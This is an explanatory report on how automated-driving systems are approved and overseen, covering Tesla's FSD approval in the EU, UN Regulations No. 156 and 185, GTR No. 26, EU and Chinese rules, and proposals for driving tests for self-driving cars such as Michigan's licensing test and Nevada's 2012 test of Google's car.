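The changes also helped Tesla win support elsewhere. Germany had objected to the name "Full Self-Driving" and the 50% setting, and said it would vote for EU approval if Tesla changed both. Lithuania had been the first country to recognise the Dutch approval (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, 2026), and others followed. By late November, Tesla had the backing of 12 member states, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*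 (2026). It needs at least 15, representing 65% of the EU's population. France and Sweden were still withholding support because of concerns about speeding. A vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

In late November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected customers. Prior reports Tesla's claim that this version handles safety-critical situations 25 times more effectively than the previous one. If Tesla brings it to Europe, the company will find it hard to claim such a large improvement and also argue that the old test results still apply.

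### Can the manufacturer judge its own changes?

Critics can fairly object that Regulation No. 156 lets the company releasing an update decide whether it must be reported to an authority. Reporting may mean delay and more tests, so the company has a reason to conclude that the update doesn't matter. It may also make an honest mistake, especially about a retrained network.

Authorities must periodically check the manufacturer's decisions about updates, "particularly" where it chose not to notify them. Because the manufacturer has to record what each update may affect and whether it sought approval, it can't easily claim later that nobody considered the question. A false record could also be useful evidence after a crash.

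The approval authority may check only a sample of the updates that a manufacturer releases without notifying it. Suppose a manufacturer releases 40 such updates between two audits and should have reported one of them. If the authority picks eight at random, it has a 20% chance of selecting that one. If the manufacturer should have reported three, the chance of selecting at least one rises to about 50%. Auditors can do better by concentrating on updates to brakes and perception models, provided that the manufacturer's descriptions are accurate enough to identify them.

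Timing is a bigger weakness, because an over-the-air update can reach a whole fleet within days, while the authority normally checks a manufacturer's production controls every three years. It may inspect sooner, but it needs a reason to. An audit is therefore better at correcting a careless manufacturer than at stopping a particular bad update.

The penalties are also blunt. An authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate or its approval for software updates, but the regulation itself provides no fines. Withdrawing the approval could stop the sale of every model that uses the same update system, so a regulator might hesitate to do it over one misjudged braking update, and the manufacturer would know that. Withdrawal also would not repair the cars already on the road.

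Enforcement can be even harder when responsibility is divided between authorities. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another had granted the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority should do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, and suggested better exchange of information in the short term. In May 2026, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands jointly proposed amendments on the subject.

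Sending every update to an authority would be a poor remedy, because officials would spend much of their time on minor features such as music players, and urgent security fixes would be delayed. Combining records and audits seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary software, whose effects engineers can usually trace. Retrained perception and driving models need stricter oversight, because the manufacturer often can't know whether their behaviour has changed until it has tested them widely. Authorities could require the manufacturer to notify them of every retraining before release, even when it expects no effect on the approval, or agree in advance which changes it may make on its own.

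## How do the 2026 UN rules approve a system that drives itself?

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum adopted two closely related sets of rules for vehicles that drive themselves, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover any automated driving system (ADS) that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), even if it sometimes prompts a person to take over. They would apply to a car that drives itself on the motorway while its owner reads, but not to Tesla's FSD Supervised, whose driver must keep watching the road.

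Officials applying these rules spend much of their effort examining the manufacturer's organisation and reasoning. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the drafts relied more on this examination, and on monitoring vehicles in use, than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Adopted by the forum, but not yet in force

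Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. A UN regulation binds the members that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. After the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object, in a notice dated 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. It won't enter into force for members that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

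Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2026), correctly told carmakers to expect Regulation No. 185 to enter into force in January 2027. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under it. Some reports gave much earlier dates, which the UN's own notice rules out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put entry into force about a month after the June vote, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July.

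GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template for national rules and doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin incorporating some or all of a GTR into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it has decided it can't. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving instead of proposing a binding rule based on the GTR. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety management, safety cases and monitoring, so American companies may first encounter many of the GTR's ideas as voluntary advice.

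UN experts are also writing a guidance document to help authorities interpret both texts the same way. It adds no obligations, and the forum expects to vote on it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). If Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January, the first applicants may have to work from a draft of the guidance.

### How safe is safe enough?

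An ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The draft GTR also required it to drive without causing collisions and to follow traffic law. When it can't safely continue, it must stop the vehicle in what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, for example on the hard shoulder.

Experts haven't agreed how to measure a competent and careful driver. The draft text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea and how they allow for national differences, and it treats no single method as better than the others. One company might use the crash statistics of sober, experienced drivers while another models how quickly an attentive driver brakes, and the two could reach opposite verdicts on the same car.

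In comments to NHTSA in February 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, and Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit consumer group, objected that the benchmark lacks objective criteria. The Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers can measure the human standard. But "unreasonable" risk is no easier to measure than "careful" driving. Consumer Reports' proposal is better because it keeps the comparison with a human driver as a general idea and adds criteria that a regulator can check.

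The Alliance also considers the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because other road users are unpredictable and a car needs room to stop. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard needs about 12 metres even if it reacts instantly, so it can't avoid a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead. But the ban covers only collisions that the system's driving causes, and most people would say the pedestrian caused this one. If a careful driver would already have slowed down on that street, the cause would be harder to decide.

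### Auditing the manufacturer

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to manage safety over the product's life. The system covers how the manufacturer identifies risks, passes safety requirements on to suppliers and follows up problems after the sale. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the system.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance lists what auditors should find in the manufacturer's safety policy, including its safety principles, who is responsible for what, evidence of the company's commitment, and how it involves staff in a culture of safety. An auditor can easily check that a company has an organisation chart, but it's much harder to judge whether an engineer who finds a fault two days before a release would feel able to delay it.

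In July 2026, the drafters considered changes that would make this part of the audit easier to pass. One proposal would stop expecting companies to develop and maintain staff competence through structured training, and ask instead whether they have training plans and maintain them. Another would ask whether communication channels exist, where the current text refers to "effective communication channels". These are small edits to non-binding guidance, but they would shift the auditor's attention from whether a procedure works to whether the company has one.

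The Alliance argues that regulating a company's processes can't establish a minimum level of safety, because the outcome depends on the people involved and their judgment. It also complained that the draft GTR didn't say how often audits should happen, or whether one country would accept another country's audits. Mutual recognition of safety management systems is still on the UN group's list of future work.

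### The safety case

The manufacturer must also write a safety case for the ADS, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car will stop for pedestrians at unlit crossings. It might argue that the sensors detect a pedestrian 60 metres away, and that the car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, including half a second to react. The evidence might be measurements of both distances. A good reviewer would then ask about a pedestrian in a dark coat who steps out from behind a parked van, because the sensors may not detect that pedestrian from 60 metres away.

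Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. In a country using the GTR, a designated assessor may do this instead, according to the law firm Covington's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). The reviewer must consider whether the manufacturer has covered the situations it could reasonably foresee. The Alliance complains that the draft did not specify how many scenarios would be enough, leaving manufacturers with "an infinite test space". But if the rules set a fixed number, manufacturers could reach it with thousands of easy scenarios.

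The draft GTR also called for an independent review, but didn't specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow review by a separate team within the company, because outsiders would need access to trade secrets and there may be too few qualified reviewers. Consumer Reports wants the regulator or independent experts to check the claims, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". The disagreement matters most in the United States, where no authority approves the vehicle first.

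Even public authorities may struggle to assess safety cases well. The Alliance doubts that any country has the technical capacity to do so in the depth that the GTR envisages. The Alliance has an interest in saying this because it opposes review before deployment, but its doubt has some support, since RDW spent more than a year and a half on a driver assistance system.

Regulation No. 185 sets competence requirements for authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also apply to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere, the United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. A country can therefore have driverless cars on its roads without employing anyone able to assess them. This avoids duplicated work, but it makes every country dependent on the quality of the authority the manufacturer chose.

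### Simulation, track and road

Manufacturers are to test the ADS in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. Suppose engineers want to study a pedestrian stepping into the road at ten vehicle speeds, 20 distances, five light levels and five rain intensities, which makes 5,000 combinations. At 30 runs a day, a track team would need more than five months, whereas a simulator could finish far sooner. But simulated rain may not obscure the camera's view as real rain would, so engineers repeat some runs on the track and compare the results. Road driving then exposes the system to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

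For this reason, the authority also assesses whether the test environments are credible. The draft GTR required records of the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation. The Alliance calls this excessive and wants assessors to focus on whether the simulator's outputs are reliable. That seems right where engineers can compare the outputs with track results. But many simulated situations are too dangerous or rare to reproduce, and in those cases the skill of the people who built the simulator is part of the evidence.

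The assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. The draft GTR made these tests optional for each country and didn't define the scenarios precisely, so a carmaker can't prepare for a particular test. But it also can't tell in advance whether it will pass, and two countries may test the same system quite differently.

### Monitoring and reporting after the sale

Under in-service monitoring and reporting, the manufacturer must collect data on vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events to the authority. It must promptly notify authorities of "critical" occurrences, send short-term reports on both critical and "significant" occurrences, and report periodically on broader trends. MLIT lists correcting the problems found through monitoring as one of the main requirements.

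The Alliance objects to the draft GTR's reporting thresholds and would prefer those NHTSA already uses for crash reports. The draft counted injuries that needed medical attention, which the Alliance says could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also counted vehicles that had to be towed, although a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. Consumer Reports wants more detail in each report, such as whether the car had left its operational design domain or received remote assistance, and how far the fleet has driven with the ADS engaged.

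Another difficulty is deciding when an incident begins and ends. A driverless car might detect a fault and stop as intended, but in a bad place just after a bend, where a lorry hits it two minutes later. In July the drafters removed guidance on the stopping place from one part of the text and agreed to consider such collisions in their next phase.

Monitoring can also be slow to reveal that an update has made driving worse. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive 80,000 kilometres a year and have one reportable crash per million kilometres. The fleet would average between six and seven crashes a month. If an update made crashes 50% more frequent, the average would rise to ten. But the old software would have ten or more crashes in about one month out of seven by chance, so one bad month would prove little. Over six months, chance would be an unlikely explanation for 60 crashes instead of the expected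 40, but by then the developer might have released several more versions. This is one reason the European Commission is studying indicators based on near misses.

### What the car records

Each vehicle also needs a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-relevant information about what the ADS was doing. This information can help investigators establish, for instance, whether the system or a person was driving when a crash happened.

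Some details are still under discussion. In September, the United Kingdom set out three possible ways to record what happens after certain systems leave their operational design domain. Investigators would particularly want to know about this period, because the car has just entered conditions its manufacturer didn't design it for.

The Alliance worries about privacy and about how the recorded data, incident reports and internal safety documents could be used in American lawsuits. It wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Engineers who expect to see their doubts quoted in court may well stop writing them down. But without those analyses, people injured by a driverless car may have no way to find out what its manufacturer knew.

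### When must the authority look again?

A change to an ADS may affect its approval if it widens the operational design domain, for example by adding snow or another kind of road, or alters how the system drives within the existing domain. UN Regulation No. 156 does not specify how much driving behaviour has to change before an update affects an approval.

Regulation No. 185 leaves largely open when an update to an approved system requires new evidence. The UN experts' list of future work includes "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Extending a system approved only for dry roads to snow would obviously require new evidence. It is much less clear whether a retrained model that leaves slightly larger gaps on the same roads would, and two authorities could reasonably disagree.

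The Alliance asked for guidance that would let manufacturers make "incremental adjustments" to the operational design domain without full recertification. This is reasonable for a robotaxi service that wants to add three similar streets, but a company could add three streets every week and cover a whole city in a few years without any single addition looking important. An authority would need to compare each new domain with the one it originally examined, as well as with the previous week's.

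### The European and Chinese versions

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles has much the same requirements as the UN rules, including a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, tests, and reports on vehicles in use. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, requires a certificate for the safety management system before it approves a vehicle, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

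The EU scheme defines acceptable risk by comparison with manual driving in general, which includes tired, drunk and reckless drivers, while the UN scheme uses a competent and careful driver. If human drivers as a whole had ten crashes over a certain distance and competent, careful ones had six, an ADS with eight would meet the EU definition but not the UN's. Real comparisons are rarely this simple, because a system that prevents most drunk-driving crashes might still make errors that no sober person would.

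The EU also limited approvals to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. The cap works more like a licence condition than an ordinary product rule, since it limits the harm from a fault that the authority missed. It also slows the collection of evidence about rare crashes. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the cap for automated parking, where speeds are low and mistakes are less likely to kill. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after the regulation is adopted.

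China's counterpart is a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions to fit the country's regulatory system. A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse much of its evidence in China, but a safety case accepted in Europe may not be enough.

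### Arguments about the next phase

A new UN group is due to start work on the second phase on 7 December 2026 in The Hague, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. A developer that retrains its model every month would release about 25 versions in that time. The group must decide by consensus, so a few determined delegations could delay agreement on a contentious subject such as the threshold for updates.

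Some of the work is tidying up. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessments correspond to no requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want clearer rules for returning control to a person. These would require the car to, among other things, give stronger warnings if the person is slow to respond and stop any film it is showing once the handover begins.

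Japan has raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensors to deciding how to drive. In a conventional system, investigators can check separately whether the software detected a cyclist and whether it planned a safe path. With a single model, they may see only that the car failed to brake. In a paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledges that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive detailed maps. But it warns that their decisions are hard to inspect, and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce and the root cause of an accident hard to find. Japan wants the group to identify the problems first, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

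The group's mandate calls for rules that are based on performance and neutral between technologies, a principle the Alliance also supports. Special requirements for end-to-end systems may seem to conflict with it. If two cars drive equally safely, it seems unfair to burden one because of how its software is built. But an authority could ask for more evidence about end-to-end systems and still hold every system to the same safety standard. It has to infer from the safety case how safely a car will drive over the next ten years, and that inference is weaker if nobody can explain why the system behaves as it does.

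A Dutch proposal from October addresses retraining more directly. It would require manufacturers to have an AI management system, alongside the systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would cover how the company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors results. Authorities would regulate these processes and wouldn't need special AI tests for each product or have to re-approve model updates.

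The proposal would spare a company that retrained its driving model weekly from needing 52 decisions a year, which an authority might rush through without examining any of them properly. Auditors could examine, for example, how the company chooses training data, which officials testing a finished car would never see. The proposal also draws on existing international standards, so manufacturers wouldn't have to start from nothing.

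But a company can follow a good process and still produce a worse model. The Alliance complained that the process rules for the safety management system don't set a minimum level of safety. That complaint applies more strongly here, because the process would replace approval of the new model. Consumer Reports' worry about manufacturers judging their own safety claims also applies. An AI management system would be a useful addition to the UN rules but a poor substitute for checking the model itself. At a minimum, each retrained model should have to pass tests that the company didn't write.

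### How much of this is still one-time approval?

Regulation No. 185 is still type approval, although its monitoring duties make the process more continuous than it is for an ordinary car. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) observes that the risk of poor evidence lies mostly in records made before sale under type approval, and in reports made afterward under American self-certification. Regulation No. 185 depends heavily on both the records made before sale and the reports made afterward.

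Consumer Reports welcomed the combination of a safety management system and a safety case because it thinks an ADS's safety can't rest on "a one-time documentation exercise". It expects manufacturers to keep their safety claims valid as the software and operational design domain change. The rules push manufacturers to do this, but keeping a document up to date is different from having to persuade an authority again.

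The diagram of the UN scheme in *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* (2026), from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), shows a safety review before production, followed by monitoring, reports and the authority's analysis of them. It shows no expiry date by which the manufacturer would have to apply again, as there is for a driving licence. If a fleet's driving gets slightly worse without a reportable change or an obvious run of crashes, the authority may have no particular reason to review the approval again.

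Stricter rules on updates could close much of this gap for a system that its developer retrains and releases in numbered versions. In-field learning would be harder to accommodate, because the safety case describes the system that the manufacturer tested. If every car learned separately, the authority would have to work out which cars still matched that description.

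## Should a self-driving system have to pass a driving test?

A person gets a driving licence by driving while an examiner watches. The UN rules require far more of a manufacturer, including a safety management audit, but few people outside the industry could say what that audit involves. Nearly everyone understands a driving test, so researchers and officials have proposed one for machines several times, and some have tried it.

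### What the test measures in people

Most American driving tests cover vision, knowledge of the traffic rules and skill in handling a car, according to Sivak and Schoettle's *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2015). Applicants take the first two parts indoors and the third on the road. Dutch learners take a theory test and a practical test at the CBR, the national examiner. *Driving licences*, an official Dutch guide, states that they can take the car test at 17 but may drive only with a guardian until they are 18.

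Driving examiners don't check whether a learner can tell a child from a bollard. Sivak and Schoettle point out that American tests leave out this kind of visual recognition, presumably because everyone is good at it. They thought a computer might fail to recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, and cited as evidence the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. AI can now solve most of those puzzles, but a test that checks only the abilities that vary between people will still fail to detect when a machine lacks an ability that all people share.

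Examiners also assume that people notice when they are confused. A driver dazzled by low sun will usually slow down, even if never taught to. Examiners further assume that a skill shown once carries over to similar situations, so they don't repeat the emergency stop with a pedestrian in different clothes.

### What comes after the test

Under graduated licensing in the United States, young drivers first drive only under supervision, then alone with restrictions, and finally with a full licence. Most states ban mobile phones during the restricted stage, for example, because a novice still needs full attention to handle the car.

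Graduated licensing seems to work. Evaluations in North America, Australia and New Zealand have generally found fewer crashes among the youngest drivers after it was introduced, though partly because those teenagers drove less. Some American research also found more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some of them waited to start driving until the restrictions no longer applied, and so had less practice.

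Other rules deal with drivers who get worse after the test or who drove unusually well on the day. British drivers must renew their licences every three years from the age of 70 and declare any medical condition that affects their driving. A driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years is normally banned for at least six months. Penalty points catch habits that an exam can't, since someone who speeds every day can easily stay under the limit for 40 minutes.

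### The case for testing machines

Sivak and Schoettle argue that self-driving cars should take a driving test because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in ability, as people do. In 2015, some prototypes occasionally crossed the centre line on curves, even in good weather. CIO's *Will self-driving cars pass road tests?* reports that they want each new model to take the test, rather than every car. This would make the test part of type approval rather than individual licensing, because one pass would cover every car of that model.

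Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, wants the United States to have a national driving test for self-driving cars. In *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024), he said that American safety regulation is reactive. His test would check, among other things, whether a car can turn left without a green arrow and yield to a small pedestrian. He argued that the test would hardly hold back innovation, because a company confident enough to deploy its system widely should find it easy to pass.

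Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire later described about 50 tests in *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an article in The Hill. They had tried a range of commercial systems and found several faults that required software changes. Under their proposal, a manufacturer would pass the tests and then certify its own vehicles. This fits American practice, but it omits the most important part of licensing after the exam, an authority's power to revoke permission.

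### How the Michigan test works

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides the assessment into a Driver Licensing Test and a Driving Intelligence Test. The first puts a car through 14 common situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. The team varies the speeds and distances, and grades each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash compared with how hard human drivers brake in similar events. In the most demanding cases, the car must brake harder than 99% of those drivers did. The team leaves out cases that need little or no reaction and cases where a crash is unavoidable. It runs each remaining test case three times, and the car fails if it collides even once.

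The team tried this in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed six of the 14 situations. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Cases | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Another vehicle cutting in | 46 | 14 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| Another vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 55 |

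The two pedestrian results show why a driving test designed for humans can't simply be reused. An examiner who saw a teenager stop correctly for 50 people on marked crossings wouldn't think to check whether they also stop for people elsewhere. In one of the easier cases, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away, but Autoware braked late and too gently.

The team gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so its failures with these pedestrians came from its driving decisions, and the test didn't check its perception. In a separate trial on a real track, a Tesla running the Full Self-Driving software relied on its own cameras and passed all ten cases at about 32 km/h. Liu and colleagues meant this trial only to show that such tests are practical. Ten passes are weak evidence, because a car that fails one such case in ten on average would still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

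The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often a system crashes in ordinary traffic. Because crashes are rare, the simulator makes other drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do, and then corrects for it:

*P*(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *P*(crash | *x<sub>i</sub>*) × *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *n* is the number of simulated trips, *p* is the probability of trip *x<sub>i</sub>* in normal traffic, and *q* is its probability in the simulator. Suppose real drivers run a red light at one junction in 100,000 and simulated drivers do so at one in 100. Each simulated crash that results then counts as a thousandth of a crash.

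After about 3,500 trips, the team estimated that Autoware would crash three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware is widely used in research, and its results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. The trips also revealed a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Autoware sometimes froze in a small roundabout, but only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

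The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulator produced 2.93 human-driver crashes per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the team had used those records to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than it appears.

### Would a familiar test build trust?

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar licensing routines, such as driving exams, may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This is plausible, because a good safety record doesn't seem to have been enough to earn trust. The robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer for injuries. Liu and McGuire cite this result alongside a survey in which only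 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle. The respondents were judging self-driving vehicles in general, though, and many had probably never been in one.

More trust is useful only if the vehicle deserves it. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* cautions that people who trust automation too much may rely on it too heavily or misuse it. A driving test could encourage such excessive trust. People have a good idea of what a licensed driver can do, and they may expect the same of a licensed car, including abilities that examiners never test. The danger is greatest with driver assistance, because an owner who hears that the car has passed a driving test may stop watching the road.

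In 2025, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the testing company DEKRA offered an "Autonomous Driver Licence" at the German motor show IAA MOBILITY, open to driver assistance as well as to systems that drive themselves. The show's announcement, *Experience as a Key Element* (2025), said that a DEKRA driving instructor would decide which systems passed. TUM's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025) explains that the licence was symbolic and that applicants received detailed maps and sensor recordings of the route beforehand. TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* promoted the licence to applicants as "a strong message for your communication work", which it may well be. But a system that passes on a route its developers have studied in detail hasn't shown that it can drive anywhere else.

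### Nevada's test of Google's car

On 1 May 2012, two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles sat in the back of a Toyota Prius while Google's software drove it around Las Vegas. *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* describes the drive using test records that Harris obtained two years later. The car stopped for pedestrians, joined a freeway smoothly and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it. One examiner thought it was perhaps too cautious at some traffic lights.

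Google had chosen the 22 km test route, which it had already mapped, and had set limits on the road and weather conditions. Its engineers had to take control twice, once when the car stopped at roadworks and once when it needed help with turns, but the car passed. After further tests in Carson City, Nevada issued a licence for testing on public roads. The licence expired a year later, and Google didn't renew it for at least eight months.

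Google's test route in Nevada included no roundabouts, which the company had described as particularly challenging. The examiner Bruce Breslow told colleagues that they couldn't fail an applicant over something it admitted its vehicle couldn't yet do. His reasoning would be sound if the licence then excluded roundabouts, much as some people are licensed to drive only adapted cars. But Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could handle roundabouts safely, although no examiner had observed one on a roundabout.

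### The Dutch driving licence for cars

Licensing the car is an older idea than testing the driver. After the mayor of Mannheim banned Karl Benz's motor car from the city's main roads, Benz obtained a permit from the Grand Duchy of Baden in 1888. The permit mainly allowed the machine on the roads and did little to certify his driving, though it is often called the first driving licence.

In 2016, the European Transport Safety Council urged the EU to add a driving test for automated vehicles to type approval (Taylor, 2016, *License tests for autonomous cars*). Two years later, the Dutch infrastructure minister, Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, promised a legal framework that would amount to a driving licence "for the car itself". RDW, the Dutch approval authority, began designing it, and the CBR and an AI company called RobotTuner joined the work. Techzine's *Self-propelled cars will also have to take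 a driving test later on* called the result driving licence S, for software.

*What if technology takes over all driving tasks?* (Feddes, 2018) sets out RDW's plan. The software would first compete with an average human driver in a simulator. It would then drive scale models, which are cheap to crash, and after that a full-sized car on a test track. Finally, it would take a 45- to 60-minute exam on public roads, where it would have to handle situations from a set list. A pass would cover only particular conditions, and the manufacturer could extend the licence in steps, starting with separate tracks and motorways and later adding city streets.

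As part of the licence, RDW also wanted to monitor traffic for individual vehicles that broke the rules or endangered others, and have auditors recheck them or take them off the road. RDW officials kept this part in the shorter version of the plan they described in Compact's *Self-driving vehicles* in 2020.

No car appears to have received the licence, and it is unclear whether the government ever formally dropped it. According to a February 2024 parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service, automated driving systems were on Dutch roads only in experiments. Two years later, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026) still described automated transport as about to arrive. Type approval now includes much of what was planned for the licence, since Regulation No. 185 also combines simulation, track tests,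 road tests and monitoring. RDW itself has moved far from a one-hour exam, as its lengthy examination of Tesla's driver assistance showed.

### A road test for each city

Germany still requires something closer to a driving test. A fully automated vehicle needs type approval and then a permit for the area where it will operate. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) explains that independent experts assess how the vehicle drives there in real traffic before the authorities grant the permit.

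In June 2026, TÜV-Verband, an association of inspection companies, presented a trial of this road test in Berlin. A research car from TUM drove the same route three times while three teams of inspectors graded it independently, which is a sensible way to check whether the result depends on who is grading. According to TÜV-Verband, the permit application was fictitious, and the trial aimed to see whether the legal procedure works in practice. The early results were positive, although the car couldn't have received a real permit because it lacked a system for technical supervision.

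The digital industry association Bitkom wants a narrower check. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that officials should assess only whether the area's infrastructure is suitable, and not reassess the vehicle's technical performance. Both associations have a stake in the outcome, since TÜV's members carry out inspections and Bitkom's members would have to undergo them. TÜV has the better argument when a vehicle first arrives in a city, because signals and traffic management differ from place to place, and whether a junction is suitable depends partly on the system crossing it.

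German law also requires a test drive as part of an extended check before a vehicle sets off. Bitkom considers this unnecessary now that vehicles can diagnose their own faults. A short drive might expose a crooked camera that the self-diagnosis missed, but it would reveal little about how well the vehicle makes driving decisions.

### Koopman's twelve-year-old

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, objected to the idea in *A driver test for self-driving cars* (2016). He pointed out that a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still can't get a licence. American states generally also require drivers to be about 16, because driving takes maturity. A driver has to recognise when something is wrong, improvise when something strange happens and allow for other people having a bad day. A road test isn't meant to measure this maturity because the age limit covers it, but a car designed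 in the last few months has met no equivalent requirement.

Koopman would accept rigorous engineering as a substitute for a human driver's age. He argued that nobody can judge the quality of other life-critical software without looking at how the developers worked, and that a test of basic functions can at most prove that a system is unsafe.

This is a strong objection to using a driving test alone, and Liu concedes that no test could prevent all crashes. The objection is weaker where the test is one of several requirements. Under Regulation No. 185, auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management and reviewers examine its safety case, which is roughly what Koopman asked for. American federal law requires neither the engineering evidence nor the test, so Liu's proposal would add only the test.

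An examiner could also test some aspects of maturity directly, for example by covering a camera halfway through the drive to see whether the car detects the blockage and stops somewhere safe. But such tests would cover only problems the examiner had thought of.

### Rare mistakes and familiar questions

A short exam is also very unlikely to catch a rare mistake. If a system does something dangerous once every 1,000 hours, a one-hour exam has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. If 1,000 robotaxis each used that system for ten hours a day, the fleet would make the mistake about ten times a day in total.

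Liu and colleagues reply that people worry too much about unusual situations. They cite research in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without odd road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but crashes in ordinary conditions can still be rare. A car may cross the same junction safely 10,000 times and then make a mistake. Their simulated traffic addresses this problem better than their list of situations does, especially since a developer might need hundreds of millions of miles of real driving to get the same evidence.

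Developers can also tune software to a test without cheating. A company that knows the 14 situations can train its system on thousands of examples of each. The system will then drive better in those situations, but its result will be a less reliable guide to how it drives in others. Human learners practise on test routes too, but most of what they learn there is useful elsewhere. Liu's team makes tuning harder by randomising the traffic in its simulated town. For a road exam, the authority could publish the kinds of situation it will test but keep the particular cases secret so that applicants can't rehearse them.

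Examiners would also have to decide what counts as good driving. Sivak and Schoettle ask whether a car should pass by obeying the traffic laws or by breaking them as people do. A car that joins a motorway at the speed limit may be in danger if everyone else is driving much faster, but an authority could hardly reward speeding.

### Could a machine have a learner's permit?

Sivak and Schoettle want a test for machines but doubt that graduated licensing suits them. It works for teenagers because easy driving prepares them for harder driving. A self-driving car, they argue, either has the hardware and software for driving at night or it doesn't, and daytime trips won't improve its night vision. They allow an exception if a manufacturer chooses to exclude conditions such as night driving and snow. Its cars could then take a test for the remaining conditions and receive a restricted licence. The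 cars could take the full test once better hardware or software was available.

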